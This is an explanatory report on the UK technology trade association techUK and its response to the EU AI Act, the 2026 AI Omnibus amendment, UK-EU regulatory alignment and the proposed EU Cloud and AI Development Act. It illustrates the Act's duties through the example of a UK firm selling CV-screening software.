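# techUK on the EU AI Act and international alignment of AI rules

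## What techUK is and how the EU AI Act reaches UK companies

techUK is the trade association of the UK technology industry. It lobbies government for its members, briefs them on new law and runs events where they meet customers and officials. The EU AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force in August 2024, and the EU amended it in July 2026. The UK left the EU in 2020 and has no equivalent law, but UK companies that sell AI into Europe still have to comply with the Act. A good part of what techUK asks of governments on AI concerns the cost of working under both sets of rules.

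### Whom techUK represents

The association dates from 2013. In its membership brochure, techUK (2026) says it has over 1,100 members, more than 700 of them small and medium-sized enterprises (SMEs). Full members supply digital technology. Law firms, consultancies and accountants with an interest in the sector can join as affiliates.

Many of techUK's biggest members are American. A techUK announcement about a government skills programme names Amazon, Google, IBM, Microsoft and Salesforce as members, alongside UK companies such as BT and Sage. The directors listed in techUK's *Our board* include executives of Adobe, HP, Intel, Salesforce and Visa, as well as of BT, BAE Systems and several small companies such as the cyber security firm CyberHive. techUK therefore represents both the British arms of companies that build the largest AI models and small firms that buy access to those models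 and build products on them, two groups whose interests in AI regulation only partly overlap.

techUK's articles of association, last amended in July 2021, reserve up to ten board seats for small and medium-sized companies (SMEs) (techUK, 2021). A nominations committee proposes up to 24 more directors, who may also come from small firms. SMEs make up nearly two-thirds of the membership but are guaranteed less than a third of these seats.

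techUK is a company limited by guarantee, which means that it has members instead of shareholders. Members pay a fee when they join and again each year, at a level that the board sets. The association also sells sponsorship packages and a software escrow service, in which it holds a supplier's source code in case the customer ever needs it. The brochure gives no income figures, so it does not show what share of the money comes from the largest members.

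Two of techUK's policy staff work from Brussels, according to its *International Policy and Trade* page: Sabina Ciofu, who leads its international policy and spent nearly a decade as an adviser in the European Parliament, and Theo Maiziere, its EU policy manager since 2024. They are contacts for a members' group that helps companies "feed their views to European decision-makers", according to techUK's *EU Policy Working Group* page. Since Brexit the UK government has had no part in making EU law, so a Brussels office is one of the few direct routes UK companies have left to influence it. It is hard to tell how much lobbying techUK does there, because the brochure reports 47 engagements with ministers and 283 meetings with civil servants for 2025 but gives no separate count for the EU institutions.

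### The Act's risk tiers and its reach beyond the EU

The AI Act regulates AI mainly by what people use it for. The European Commission's *AI Act* page describes four levels of risk. The Act bans nine practices, including social scoring, emotion recognition at work and the untargeted scraping of images to build facial recognition databases. Eight of these bans have applied since February 2025. The ninth, on systems that generate non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material, takes effect in December 2026.

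High-risk AI systems are the tier below the banned ones, and companies may sell them only under strict duties. A system can be high-risk because its use is listed in Annex III of the Act, which covers fields such as recruitment, credit scoring and education, or because it is part of a product that EU safety law already regulates, such as a surgical robot (Annex I). Limited-risk systems, such as customer service chatbots, carry transparency duties, which require that people know they are dealing with a machine. Everything else, such as spam filters, is minimal risk and carries hardly any duties. General-purpose AI models, which can write text or code on almost any subject, have their own chapter of rules, and the EU AI Office, a Commission body, supervises them.

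The law firm Higgs LLP's guide *Does the EU AI Act apply to your UK business?* (2026) points out that an AI system's risk tier depends on what the system does and whom it affects. The company's size does not decide the tier.

Article 2 of the Act sets out who has to comply. It distinguishes providers, who develop a system (or have one developed) and put it on the market under their own name, from deployers, who use a system in their work. It covers providers that place a system on the EU market "irrespective of whether those providers are established or located within the Union". It also covers providers and deployers outside the EU "where the output produced by the AI system is used in the Union".

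The clause on output covers more than many exporters would expect. Suppose a recruitment agency in Manchester runs a screening tool on its own computers and emails a shortlist to a client in Munich. The Act covers the agency as a deployer because the client uses the output in Germany, even though no software has crossed the border. The clause's limits are less clear. Article 2 refers to output that "is used" in the EU, while recital 22, in the Act's explanatory preamble, refers to output "intended to be used" there. Recitals are not binding, but courts consult them when a provision is ambiguous. The recital's reading would favour a UK company whose customer forwards a result to Paris without telling the company.

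Article 2 also excludes military and national security uses, systems built solely for scientific research, and private individuals' personal use. A company may also develop and test a product before sale without triggering the Act, but this exclusion does not cover tests in real-world conditions, such as a trial on real applicants at a German employer.

### A UK firm with a German customer

A UK company might sell CV-screening software to an employer in Germany. The software scores applications against the job description and ranks them for the recruiter.

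The company is a provider because it developed the product and sells it in Germany under its own name, even though it is based in the UK. If it kept the software on UK servers and sent only the rankings, the output clause would still cover it. The German employer is the deployer and has lighter duties, such as following the instructions for use and telling applicants that a high-risk system is involved in the decision.

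The product is high-risk because recruitment is an Annex III use, and the European Commission gives CV-sorting software as an example. Article 6 exempts listed systems from the high-risk category if they pose no significant risk, for instance because they perform a narrow procedural task such as converting CVs into a common format. The exemption does not cover any system that profiles people, and scoring applicants on their work history is profiling.

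Higgs LLP lists risk management, data governance, documentation, human oversight and, where required, conformity assessment among the requirements for high-risk systems. Applied to this company, the main duties look like this:

| Duty | What the company has to do |
|---|---|
| Risk management (Article 9) | Identify how the software could harm applicants, for instance by marking down people who took career breaks, reduce those risks, and repeat the exercise for as long as the product is on sale |
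| Data governance (Article 10) | Check the training data for gaps and bias |
| Documentation and logs (Articles 11 and 12) | Write a technical file on the design and testing before sale, and build the software so that it records its own operation |
| Human oversight (Article 14) | Design the product so that a recruiter can understand a ranking and overrule it |
| EU representative (Article 22) | Appoint someone inside the EU to deal with the authorities |
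| Conformity assessment (Article 43) | Check the product against the requirements, sign a declaration and apply the CE mark |
| Registration (Article 49) | Enter itself and the product in an EU database |

A German competitor would face every row except the one on the EU representative, which is a cost of being outside the Union.

A conformity assessment checks that a product meets the legal requirements before it is sold. An outside body has to carry it out for some products, but the Act allows providers of recruitment software to do it themselves, through a procedure called internal control. This is cheaper, but the company must decide what "appropriate" human oversight or data quality means in practice, and defend its decision if an authority disagrees.

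Harmonised standards are supposed to fill that gap. These are European technical standards, and once the EU has cited one in its Official Journal, anyone who follows it is presumed to comply with the law it supports. A small company can then follow the standard instead of interpreting the Act for itself. But the standards came late. The EU attributed a compliance burden "heavier than expected" to delays in the standards and in national assessment arrangements, in a recital to its *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the July 2026 amendment known as the AI Omnibus. The amendment also postponed the high-risk duties.

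Once those duties apply, a company of this kind could face large penalties for breaching them. Most breaches by providers carry a maximum fine of €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, according to the summary in Eduverse's *Artificial Intelligence Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689)*. For an SME, the maximum is the lower of the two amounts, so a company with a turnover of €4 million could be fined up to €120,000. Authorities can also take the product off the EU market, which may hurt a small exporter more than the fine.

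### The same product in the UK

If the company sells the same software to an employer in Leeds, it doesn't have to register in a database or complete an AI-specific assessment before the sale. The UK has left AI to its existing regulators, which apply the laws they already enforce. They include the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) for personal data, the Financial Conduct Authority for finance and Ofcom for communications. A 2023 government white paper gave them five general principles to follow (safety, transparency, fairness, accountability and a means of redress) but did not put them into statute. *The EU AI Act*, an explainer written in about 2024 by the CBI, a general business association, calls this a "light touch approach" without a super-regulator.

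The Leeds sale is still regulated. Data protection law governs what the software may do with an applicant's CV, and the Equality Act 2010 applies if its rankings lead the employer to discriminate. But these laws mostly concern how the employer treats people, and they don't require an AI-specific file from the supplier before sale.

Parliament had passed no general AI law by early December 2026. A private member's bill to create a central AI authority entered the House of Lords in March 2025 but had made little progress a year later, according to *EU-UK digital cooperation* (Niestadt, 2026), a note for the European Parliament's research service. Pressure for a government bill has grown since. In September 2026 the Joint Committee on Human Rights called the existing law "patchy and confused" in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026). It urged ministers to bring in an AI bill, a new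 regulator, bans on the most dangerous uses and risk-based rules for others. These changes would bring UK law much closer to the structure of the AI Act. The committee's recommendations do not bind the government, which had not introduced a bill by early December.

### Alignment, interoperability and mutual recognition

Proposals to help companies like this one tend to use three terms, sometimes loosely, for measures that would affect the company quite differently.

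Regulatory alignment means that one jurisdiction adopts the same rules as another, or equivalent ones. (It does not refer here to aligning AI systems with human values.) If the UK aligned with the AI Act, the company could use one compliance process for both Leeds and Germany. But it would lose the lighter UK regime, and a competitor that never exports would take on new duties. Alignment alone would not remove the need for an EU representative or an entry in the EU database, because the UK would still be a third country. Neither side has to align with the other, because the post-Brexit trade agreement, as Niestadt notes, recognises each party's "right to regulate".

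Under regulatory interoperability, the two sets of rules stay different, but work done for one also counts, or at least helps, under the other. The ICO might accept the company's Article 9 risk file as part of the data protection assessment that UK law requires, or both jurisdictions might rely on the same technical standard for testing for bias. The company would write most of its paperwork once and add each market's specific requirements. The work saved would depend on the details, since an authority that treats a foreign document as "helpful" can still demand a new one.

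A mutual recognition agreement is a treaty under which each side accepts tests or certificates from the other side's approved bodies. It would help makers of regulated products more than sellers of office software. A UK maker of surgical robots, for example, needs a certificate from an EU-approved body, and Article 39 of the Act allows bodies in other countries to do this work if the EU has an agreement with the country concerned. An agreement would change almost nothing for the CV-screening company, because recruitment software needs no outside certificate.

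### techUK's general stance

The association says on its *AI & Data* page that it has "long advocated" a "pragmatic, flexible and pro-innovation" approach to regulation. It names three priorities for UK legislation: a fair allocation of liability along the AI supply chain, timely and expert oversight, and proportionate rules that don't keep new companies out of the market or stop small ones growing. On oversight, it mentions its work with the AI Security Institute, the government body that tests advanced models.

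Few companies would object to any of that, and the page does not say what a fair allocation of liability would be. The CV-screening company may well have built its product on a model from Google or Microsoft. Under the AI Act, it is still the provider of the high-risk system, although the model's supplier has to give it certain technical information. The Joint Committee on Human Rights thinks large developers have too much freedom to pass liability on to the businesses that deploy their systems, and that responsibility should lie with whoever is best able to prevent the harm. techUK's members include both large developers and their business customers, and both groups can support a "fair" allocation.

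## techUK's response to the AI Act and its 2026 amendment

Most of what techUK has published on the AI Act is briefing for members, with an occasional sentence of opinion. Those opinions are mainly about timing and legal certainty, and much less about whether the high-risk duties are right.

### Early commentary, 2023 and 2024

techUK was running events on the Act while the European Parliament was still debating it. At one in May 2023, a panel of lawyers and the founder of Enzai, an AI governance company, compared the EU's detailed approach, modelled on product safety law, with the UK's looser principles. According to techUK's *Event round-up* (2023), the speakers thought common standards and definitions were crucial to interoperability. They also discussed whether the UK could keep its flexible approach when technology leaders were themselves asking for regulation. These were the panel's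 views, and techUK did not adopt them as policy.

When EU negotiators reached a provisional agreement in December 2023, techUK said in its briefing *The AI Act* that it would wait for the final text before working out the consequences for members. Its one substantive question was how the Act would be "interoperable with the UK's planned approach".

techUK returned to the question in March 2024. A week after the Parliament voted for the Act, it invited members to a session on the law's effect outside the EU and on what interoperability between the UK and EU could look like. The speakers came from BSI (the UK's national standards body), the AI governance company Holistic AI, and two law firms. Innovate UK Business Connect's *Demystifying the EU AI Act* also advertised a webinar where Sue Daley, techUK's director of technology and innovation, was due to give a UK business view of the Act alongside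 the Federation of Small Businesses. At this stage techUK was raising the question of interoperability but leaving its panels to answer it.

### The proposal of November 2025

The European Commission proposed the AI Omnibus on 19 November 2025, as part of a wider package that would also amend EU data protection and cyber security law. The Omnibus was mainly intended to delay the AI Act's high-risk duties. Those for Annex III uses such as recruitment, due in August 2026, would start no later than the end of 2027, and those for AI in regulated products no later than August 2028. The Commission could start the duties earlier if standards and guidance were ready.

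The proposal also contained smaller concessions. It would have dropped companies' duty to ensure that their staff understand AI, and ended registration for systems that work in a high-risk field but qualify for an exemption. It would extend some of the Act's allowances for SMEs to companies with up to 750 staff and €150 million in turnover.

techUK, in *EU simplification agenda* (2025), called the proposal an "ambitious first step". Its main warning was about procedure. A Commission proposal does not suspend the law that it would amend, so the original dates would stand until the Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, had agreed a text and the EU had published it. If they missed August 2026, the high-risk duties would start on schedule, and for a time authorities could enforce duties that the EU was about to postpone. techUK said that a quick agreement was crucial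 to give certainty to businesses operating in the EU. It also noted that some members of the Parliament from the Greens, Renew and the Socialists and Democrats were already sceptical.

### Eight months of negotiation

techUK's *Dispatch from Brussels* (2026) reported on 9 February that the member states' first draft removed the Commission's power to start the duties early. Companies gained a date they could plan around and lost nothing, since the Commission could only have brought the dates forward. The dispatch also reported that the Commission had missed its 2 February deadline for guidelines on which systems count as high-risk. Companies were therefore still preparing for August without official guidance on whether the duties covered them.

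Member states settled their negotiating position in mid-March, and techUK wrote on 23 March that it expected a deal by May. But negotiators met for roughly 12 hours on 28 April without reaching an agreement, techUK reported on 30 April.

The main obstacle was Annex I, the list of EU product safety laws that can make an AI system high-risk. For products in Section A of the list, the AI Act's requirements apply directly, on top of the product's own safety law. For products in Section B, most of the Act does not apply, and the EU writes corresponding AI requirements into the product's own law instead. The Parliament wanted to move every product from Section A to Section B, and the Council resisted.

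The two sides reached a compromise on 7 May, after another nine hours of talks. The Parliament's lead committees backed it on 2 June by 93 votes to 4, with 15 abstentions, according to Agence Europe's *Provisional agreement on 'digital omnibus' gets green light* (2026). The full Parliament approved it on 16 June and the Council on 29 June, according to Osborne Clarke's *Regulatory Outlook*. The EU published the law on 24 July, and it entered into force on 27 July. Without it, the high-risk duties would have started six days later, so techUK's warning in November was realistic.

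### techUK's summary and the published law

techUK published its account of the deal, *EU AI Omnibus Deal Reached* (2026), on the day of the agreement, and cautioned that negotiators still had to finalise the wording. Most of its dates match the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the AI Omnibus as published. One does not, and two others need more detail.

| Provision | Date before the amendment | techUK's summary, 7 May | Published law |
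|---|---|---|---|
| High-risk duties, Annex III uses | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk duties, Annex I products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 | 2 August 2028 |
| Marking of AI-generated content | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 | 2 December 2026, but only for systems already on the market before 2 August 2026 |
| Bans on AI for non-consensual intimate imagery and child sexual abuse material | None | 2 February 2027 | 2 December 2026 |
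| National "sandboxes", where companies test new systems under supervision | 2 August 2026 | Later, no date given | 2 August 2027 |

The error on the bans matters most, because they apply from 2 December 2026 and a company that relied on the May summary would have expected two more months to prepare. (The Commission's list of nine prohibited practices counts the two bans as one.) The bans are also narrower than techUK's one-line descriptions suggest. A provider breaks the law if it sells a system that is intended to produce such material, or one that can foreseeably and repeatedly produce it and lacks reasonable safeguards. The maker of a general image generator can therefore comply by building in adequate filters and acting on reports of misuse.

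The AI Act requires providers of generative AI to mark their output so that others can detect its origin. Industry had asked for a twelve-month grace period for this duty and got four months. techUK reported the length correctly but left out a condition in the published law, under which a provider that launched a new image generator in September 2026, for example, had no grace period.

The old date for Annex I products has also caused confusion. *Digital Omnibus on AI to delay EU AI Act*, Beard's guide for clients of the law firm Brabners, gives August 2026 as the old date for both groups of high-risk systems. The date for products was actually August 2027, so their makers gained one year, not two.

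### Machinery, medical devices and radio equipment

techUK called the compromise on Annex I the "single most consequential outcome" for providers of industrial AI. Machinery moved to Section B, while medical devices, diagnostic tests and radio equipment stayed in Section A. A UK manufacturer of packing robots will now deal mainly with the EU's Machinery Regulation, but a manufacturer of surgical robots still has to satisfy both the medical device rules and the AI Act.

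Machinery manufacturers will still have to meet the substance of the high-risk requirements, because the amendment obliges the Commission to add corresponding requirements to the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. Manufacturers avoid some duplicated procedure, though how much will depend on what the Commission writes.

Manufacturers of products in Section A did get some relief. By August 2027 the Commission must specify where product law already gives equivalent protection, so that it can limit the matching duties in the AI Act. The law also narrows the definition of a "safety component", an AI feature that can make a product high-risk. Features that serve only convenience or efficiency no longer count, unless their failure would endanger someone. Under a further exception, which techUK's May summary omits, radio equipment does not become high-risk if it needs outside testing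 only because of radio interference that poses no danger to health or safety.

### What has applied since August 2026

The delay covers the high-risk duties and leaves most of the Act's other dates unchanged. The transparency rules in Article 50 have applied since 2 August 2026, and they cover UK businesses too, as the law firm RWK Goodman explains in *The Impact of the Enforcement of the EU AI Act* (2026). Besides the duty on chatbots, they require anyone who publishes a deepfake to label it. AI-generated text on matters of public interest must also be labelled, unless a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility. National authorities have been able to enforce these rules since that date, according to the law firm Kingsley Napley (2026).

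The 2026 amendment only partly adopted two of the concessions in the November proposal. Companies must still take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI, but they no longer have to guarantee a particular level. Providers that rely on an exemption from the high-risk category must still register, but with a shorter form.

The rules for general-purpose models also kept their timetable, and techUK has continued to brief members about them. In August, Maiziere (2026) reported in *Dispatch from Brussels* on a meeting between the EU AI Office and companies that have signed its code of practice for these models. Participants discussed clauses under which a developer might match a competitor that had released an unsafe model. The AI Office said that companies could rely on such a clause only in exceptional circumstances and with safeguards. Maiziere advised members to read this statement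 carefully because it narrows the clause considerably. The advice helps members comply with the code, but Maiziere took no position on whether the AI Office is right.

### What the delay means for the CV-screening company

A UK company that sells CV-screening software to a German employer now has until 2 December 2027 to meet the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems, sixteen months longer than before. DIGITALEUROPE's *Omnibus joint industry letter* (2026), a statement by European business groups, puts the cost of dedicated compliance staff at about €100,000 a year. At that rate, a company that hired one specialist sixteen months later would save roughly €130,000. However, the estimate comes from industry, and a company that delayed hiring until the deadline would have no time to prepare.

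The company may gain more from the exemption for systems already on the market. Under Article 111 of the amended Act, the high-risk duties do not apply to a system that was on the market before they took effect, unless its design changes significantly afterwards. If the company makes its first EU sale in spring 2027, it can keep selling the same version after December 2027 without a conformity assessment or a CE mark. The original Act had a similar exemption with a cut-off of August 2026, so the delay has given the company sixteen more months to qualify.

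It is unclear how long a software company could rely on this. The law's preamble refers to a "type and model" whose design stays the same, which fits a machine better than a product that changes every few weeks. Fixing a button would presumably not count as a significant change, while rebuilding the ranking model probably would. The preamble does not address retraining the same model on new data, which falls somewhere in between. If the company sells to public authorities, both the company and those authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless.

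Other changes will make the duties lighter once they apply. As an SME, the company can use a simplified form for its technical documentation and a simpler quality management system. It may also get information more easily from the supplier of the AI model its product is built on. The Act already required the two to agree in writing what the supplier would provide, and the European Parliament and Council have now made breaches of that duty punishable by fines. This is one concrete answer to how liability should be divided along the supply chain, where techUK asks only for a "fair" allocation.

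The company still has to check the transparency rules today. If its software includes a chatbot that answers applicants' questions, applicants must be able to tell that it is a machine.

### DIGITALEUROPE's demand for deeper reform

DIGITALEUROPE, a Brussels-based federation of technology trade associations and large companies, asked the EU in *AI Act delay is not enough* (February 2026) to split the proposal in two, so that lawmakers could pass the postponement quickly and then review the Act's structure without a deadline. Otherwise, it argued, the rush to secure a delay would "freeze unresolved problems for years".

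DIGITALEUROPE's *AI omnibus a necessary pause to enable real simplification* (2026) identified double regulation as a structural problem. It argued that AI requirements for regulated products should operate through each sector's own law. The Commission had already proposed this for medical devices, and DIGITALEUROPE wanted the same for comparable products.

In May it got part of what it wanted. DIGITALEUROPE (2026) called the deal a "major win" for manufacturers but its treatment of medical devices a missed opportunity. It estimated that moving machinery would save a typical SME up to €600,000 in its first year.

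The collapse of the talks in April partly supports the federation's case for splitting the proposal, since companies nearly lost the delay because of a structural dispute. But the August deadline also pressed the Council to compromise, and without it the Council might have had less reason to concede on machinery.

techUK did not make these demands in its briefings on the Omnibus. It reported the dispute over Annex I without saying which products should move, and it welcomed the fixed dates because they gave "greater legal certainty". DIGITALEUROPE also argued from legal certainty, but as a reason to settle the dates first and reopen the rest of the Act afterwards.

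DIGITALEUROPE's position is not necessarily techUK's. techUK's *Our partners* lists the federation as a partner and describes it as a body of 40 national trade associations and 76 corporations, but does not state that techUK is one of them. Even if it is, members of a federation may not endorse everything it publishes.

### The dispute over delay

Reuters' *EU countries, lawmakers clinch provisional deal on watered-down AI rules* (2026) reported that critics of the deal said Europe was caving in to Big Tech. Postponing the high-risk duties leaves the people they are meant to protect with fewer safeguards. If a biased screening tool rejects a job applicant in Munich in early 2027, data protection and discrimination law will still apply, but the AI Act will not yet require the supplier to have checked its training data for bias, or the employer to tell the applicant that a high-risk system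 was involved. The exemption for older products could extend that gap well beyond 2027.

The EU replies in the amendment's preamble that standards and national authorities were running late, so starting on time would have added costs for companies that outweighed the benefit of keeping the original date. Support for simplification went beyond industry. The European Economic and Social Committee, an advisory body of employers, trade unions and other civil society groups, backed the proposals' core aims, according to the European Commission's *Digital Omnibus* (2026).

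This reply is more convincing for some products than for others. A manufacturer of surgical robots cannot legally sell them if no approved body can issue a certificate. The CV-screening company assesses its own product, so it could already comply by testing for bias and writing a risk file without a harmonised standard. The delay still helps this company, because with a standard it would spend less and be more sure that an authority would accept the result.

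techUK's briefings of November and May do not take up the argument about protection. The fixed dates it welcomed also have a drawback for its members. If the standards are late again, the Annex III duties will still start on 2 December 2027, unless the EU amends the Act a second time.

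## techUK's proposals for linking UK and EU rules

techUK's requests about the relationship between UK and EU rules are more specific than its comments on the AI Act. During 2026 it asked for a formal partnership on digital policy, for mutual recognition of AI requirements, and for UK companies to keep their access to European public contracts.

### The request for a Digital Partnership

In May 2025, the UK and the EU held their first summit since Brexit. It produced a "strategic partnership", but Niestadt notes that the joint statement did not explicitly mention digital policy. Two months later, they announced that they would build a partnership on digital and technology, starting with a dialogue between senior officials. techUK welcomed the news and said it had been advocating for this over the previous few months.

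In May 2026 Keir Starmer, then prime minister, promised "a big leap forward" with the EU at the next summit. techUK's response, *UK-EU reset* (2026), calls for a "formal and forward-looking UK-EU Digital Partnership" but does not explain what the partnership should do about AI.

The advisory groups that monitor the post-Brexit trade agreement for business and civil society also called for closer coordination on digital regulation, in the *EU-UK DAGs joint statement* (EESC, 2026). In June, Peter Kyle, the business secretary, suggested a technology partnership with the EU like the one the UK had signed with the US, according to *UK business secretary moots tech deal with EU* (Martuscelli, 2026).

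Regulators can already cooperate without a treaty. Ofcom and the European Commission signed an administrative arrangement on online platforms in 2024, which provides for joint training, expert discussions and shared studies. It helps officials do their work but does not relieve any company of a legal duty. A Digital Partnership could easily have the same limits, so its value to exporters would depend on its terms.

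### The September 2026 report

techUK supplied some of those details in *Towards a UK–EU Partnership for a New Age* (2026), which it launched on 10 September at the UK ambassador's residence in Brussels. The report covers how far the two economies depend on each other for digital services and security, and what divergence already costs business. In the programme for the *Report launch* (2026), techUK put trade in services that companies can deliver digitally at over $350 billion. One panel was to discuss where convergence between the two frameworks is "realistic rather than aspirational".

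techUK wants the two sides to conclude mutual recognition agreements, according to MLex's *Separate UK, EU tech sovereignty pushes risk fragmentation, lobby group says* (2026), and it proposes an "AI assurance partnership" that would link the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) with the EU AI Office. It also warned that separate drives for technological sovereignty could fragment regulation and shut UK companies out of European infrastructure projects. Figueiredo (2026), in *UK diplomats back closer EU AI ties, urge more European computing power*, described the request on AI as mutual recognition of "comparable regulatory requirements".

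### How mutual recognition of AI testing could work

The AI Act already allows for agreements on testing if the outside body meets the Act's requirements or an equivalent standard, as the European Commission's *Article 39* sets out. Under Recital 127, which appears in the law firm Mishcon de Reya's guide *Article 39*, the Commission should "pursue the conclusion of mutual recognition agreements with third countries".

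If the UK and the EU signed an agreement covering medical devices that contain AI, a British testing body could certify a UK manufacturer's surgical robot for sale in the EU. The body would first have to prove that it was independent and expert enough. It would then examine the robot's training data, risk file and human controls, alongside the usual medical device checks. Its certificate would let the manufacturer sell to a hospital in Munich, and the manufacturer would no longer have to find a testing body in the EU.

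This kind of agreement changes who checks the robot, but the British body would still test it against EU law. The AI Act would still require the manufacturer to examine its data for bias, write the technical file and monitor the robot after the sale.

Relatively few AI companies would benefit from an agreement, because most high-risk uses in Annex III need no outside certificate. The main exception in the European Commission's *Article 43* is biometrics. A company that sells facial recognition software, for example, needs an outside assessment if harmonised standards do not exist or if it has not fully applied them. Article 43 also lets the Commission extend outside assessment to other Annex III uses. If the Commission did so for recruitment, the UK company that sells CV-screening software in Germany would also need a certificate and would then benefit from an agreement.

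Mutual recognition of requirements would go further than mutual recognition of tests. If the EU accepted a British rule on bias testing as equivalent to its own, the CV-screening company could follow the British rule and sell in both countries. However, the UK has no statutory equivalent for most of the EU's high-risk duties, so the EU would have little to recognise. Parliament could change that by passing the kind of AI law the Joint Committee on Human Rights recommended, but companies would lose some of the flexibility techUK wants to keep.

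### Why the EU has been reluctant

In 2025, the UK proposed a mutual recognition agreement on product testing, and the Commission dismissed it. Reland (2026) explains in *Alignment on goods, is the feeling mutual?* that the EU had little to gain. Great Britain already accepts goods with the EU's CE mark, so European manufacturers do not need British certificates. An agreement would make UK exporters more competitive and take work away from testing bodies in the EU.

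The UK has even less to offer on AI, because it does not require AI certificates and so cannot exempt European companies from getting them.

The EU has such agreements with Japan, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, and the Council recently authorised talks with South Korea. But European manufacturers are unlikely to send their products to such distant countries for testing. Switzerland, a closer parallel, got its agreement after harmonising most of its technical rules with the EU's. Reland doubts that the EU would offer the UK the same terms without a major concession, such as free movement of people.

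*Aligning for growth*, a September 2026 paper from the think tank IPPR, also concludes that the EU would be most willing to accept an agreement with "dynamic alignment", under which the UK would keep updating its laws to match the EU's. IPPR estimates that a mutual recognition agreement would raise UK exports by between £3.7 billion and £6.5 billion, or about 0.1% to 0.18% of GDP. Most of the gain would come from cars, pharmaceuticals and electronics, so the estimate offers reasonable support for an agreement on manufactured goods but is weak evidence about AI software.

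### The AI assurance partnership

AI assurance means testing, auditing and certifying AI systems to show that they do what their makers claim. techUK already leads the industry advisory group of the UK's assurance consortium, as it explains in *DSIT's AI assurance roadmap takes its next step*. Companies that sell testing tools would have an interest in a larger market.

A partnership between AISI and the AI Office would mainly concern the most advanced general-purpose models. *Looking Ahead* (Thurnherr, Uuk and colleagues, 2025), a policy brief published in Oxford eighteen months before techUK's report, examined how the two bodies could work together. It suggested common measures of model performance, a clear division of which systems each body tests, and joint tests of models after release. The two bodies might also recognise each other's results. A memorandum of understanding could be the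 first step.

If AISI had tested whether a new model could help someone make a biological weapon, for instance, the AI Office could use the result instead of repeating the test. The developer would save time, and the AI Office would benefit from AISI's experience. When the brief came out in March 2025, AISI had evaluated 16 models and the AI Office had evaluated none. According to the brief, AISI's work on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks could help developers show that they comply with the AI Act.

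The difficulty is that the AI Office is a regulator that can investigate developers for breaking the law, while AISI handles companies' confidential information without that power. A developer might be less willing to give AISI access to an unreleased model if the results could lead to an EU investigation. Thurnherr and colleagues recommend that the two bodies work separately where tests involve sensitive information or access. But that may rule out sharing some of the most useful results, such as those on weapons.

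The CV-screening company would benefit only indirectly. It might get better information about the general-purpose model its software uses, but neither body would have tested whether the finished product ranks applicants fairly.

### The Cloud and AI Development Act

In November techUK turned from AI regulation to public procurement. The Commission had proposed the Cloud and AI Development Act (CADA) on 3 June 2026, according to Großwald's *European Commission Tables Cloud and AI Development Act, Ring-Fencing Defence Procurement*. CADA would rank cloud and AI services by how free they are from foreign control, and public bodies would require higher-ranked services for more sensitive work.

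Jones Day's *European Commission's Proposed Cloud Sovereignty Framework Creates New Compliance Tiers* (2026) describes the four levels:

| Level | Main requirement |
|---|---|
| 1 | The provider stores and processes data on infrastructure in the EU |
| 2 | The provider demonstrates independence from non-EU countries and discloses its software supply chain |
| 3 | The provider is under EU ownership and control, and its staff meet citizenship criteria |
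| 4 | The provider has full control of its software supply chain, free of interference from any non-EU country |

A British company that runs an AI assistant for a German ministry could reach level 1 by renting servers in Frankfurt, but not level 3, because moving the servers does not change who owns the company. However, Jones Day notes that the Commission would have the power to recognise non-EU providers at level 3.

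techUK wants the EU to use that kind of exception. In *Protecting Sovereignty Through Partnership* (2026), it asks the EU to designate the UK as a trusted third-country provider, and to replace criteria based on nationality with technical security assurances. The two requests would help different members. Designation would mostly help UK-owned companies, while technical criteria could also let in the large American cloud providers that belong to techUK.

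### techUK's estimate of the cost

techUK says the UK exported £412.8 billion of digitally delivered services in 2025, about 36% of it to the EU. That is roughly £149 billion a year. If CADA shut the UK out of its highest levels, techUK's modelling puts the loss to the UK economy at between £19.55 billion and £22.34 billion over five years, or about £3.9 billion to £4.5 billion a year.

The annual loss is equivalent to about 3% of those exports. CADA is about cloud and AI services for public bodies, so it does not put the whole £149 billion at risk. Digitally delivered services also include banking, insurance and consultancy.

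The modelled loss depends on how much work public bodies would reserve for levels 3 and 4, which nobody knows yet, and on whether private customers would follow. Wilson Sonsini's *European Commission Publishes Proposal for Act to Reduce Reliance on Foreign Cloud* (2026) predicts that CADA would affect the public sector most immediately, but that companies would probably use it as a reference point too. Given this uncertainty, a range of less than £3 billion over five years looks too narrow.

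techUK thinks its figures are probably too low, because they leave out what UK companies would spend to qualify at the lower levels. On the other hand, they assume that the EU excludes the UK, which the Commission could avoid at level 3. techUK also has an interest in the result, since it represents companies that could lose contracts. The estimate is best read as the cost of a bad outcome, and not as a forecast.

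### The EU's case for ownership rules

According to Agence Europe's *European Commission proposes sovereignty risk assessments for public cloud services*, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology said the Commission wants Europe's "most critical and most sensitive data" to stay in Europe. Storing data in Europe does not ensure that it stays there, because a foreign government may be able to order a company under its jurisdiction to hand it over. The US CLOUD Act gives American authorities this power. The House of Lords Library reports that Microsoft France's legal director told the French Senate under oath in June 2025 that he could not guarantee that French citizens' data would never go to US authorities without French consent.

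The Commission also wants to reduce Europe's dependence on foreign suppliers, as Simmons & Simmons' *Outline on the proposal for the Cloud and AI Development Act (CADA)* explains. European cloud providers' share of the market fell from 26% to 10% between 2017 and 2020, according to Raconteur's *EU Cloud and AI Development Act*. Public contracts would give these providers a more reliable income.

techUK agrees that reducing these dependencies is legitimate and urgent. Its objection is that a company's nationality is a poor measure of whether a customer can trust it. Technical safeguards can indeed solve part of the problem. If a ministry encrypts its files and keeps the keys, the cloud provider cannot read them, whoever owns it. But an AI service usually has to process a user's text in readable form, and encryption would not help if a foreign government ordered the provider to stop serving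 the ministry.

The argument for trusting the UK in particular is stronger. In December 2025 the Commission renewed its decisions that let personal data move freely to the UK, after finding that UK law has safeguards essentially equivalent to the EU's. This makes a blanket exclusion of UK providers harder to justify, though it does not settle who should control critical infrastructure.

### The UK debate on alignment

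The UK government has been willing to follow EU rules in some sectors. UK in Changing Europe's *Alignment and Divergence Report* (2026) quotes the Chancellor as saying that "economic gravity is reality" and promising to look at where else the UK could align. But ministers have kept the UK's lighter approach to AI. British diplomats at techUK's September launch supported closer cooperation with the EU and more European computing power, neither of which would require the UK to adopt the AI Act.

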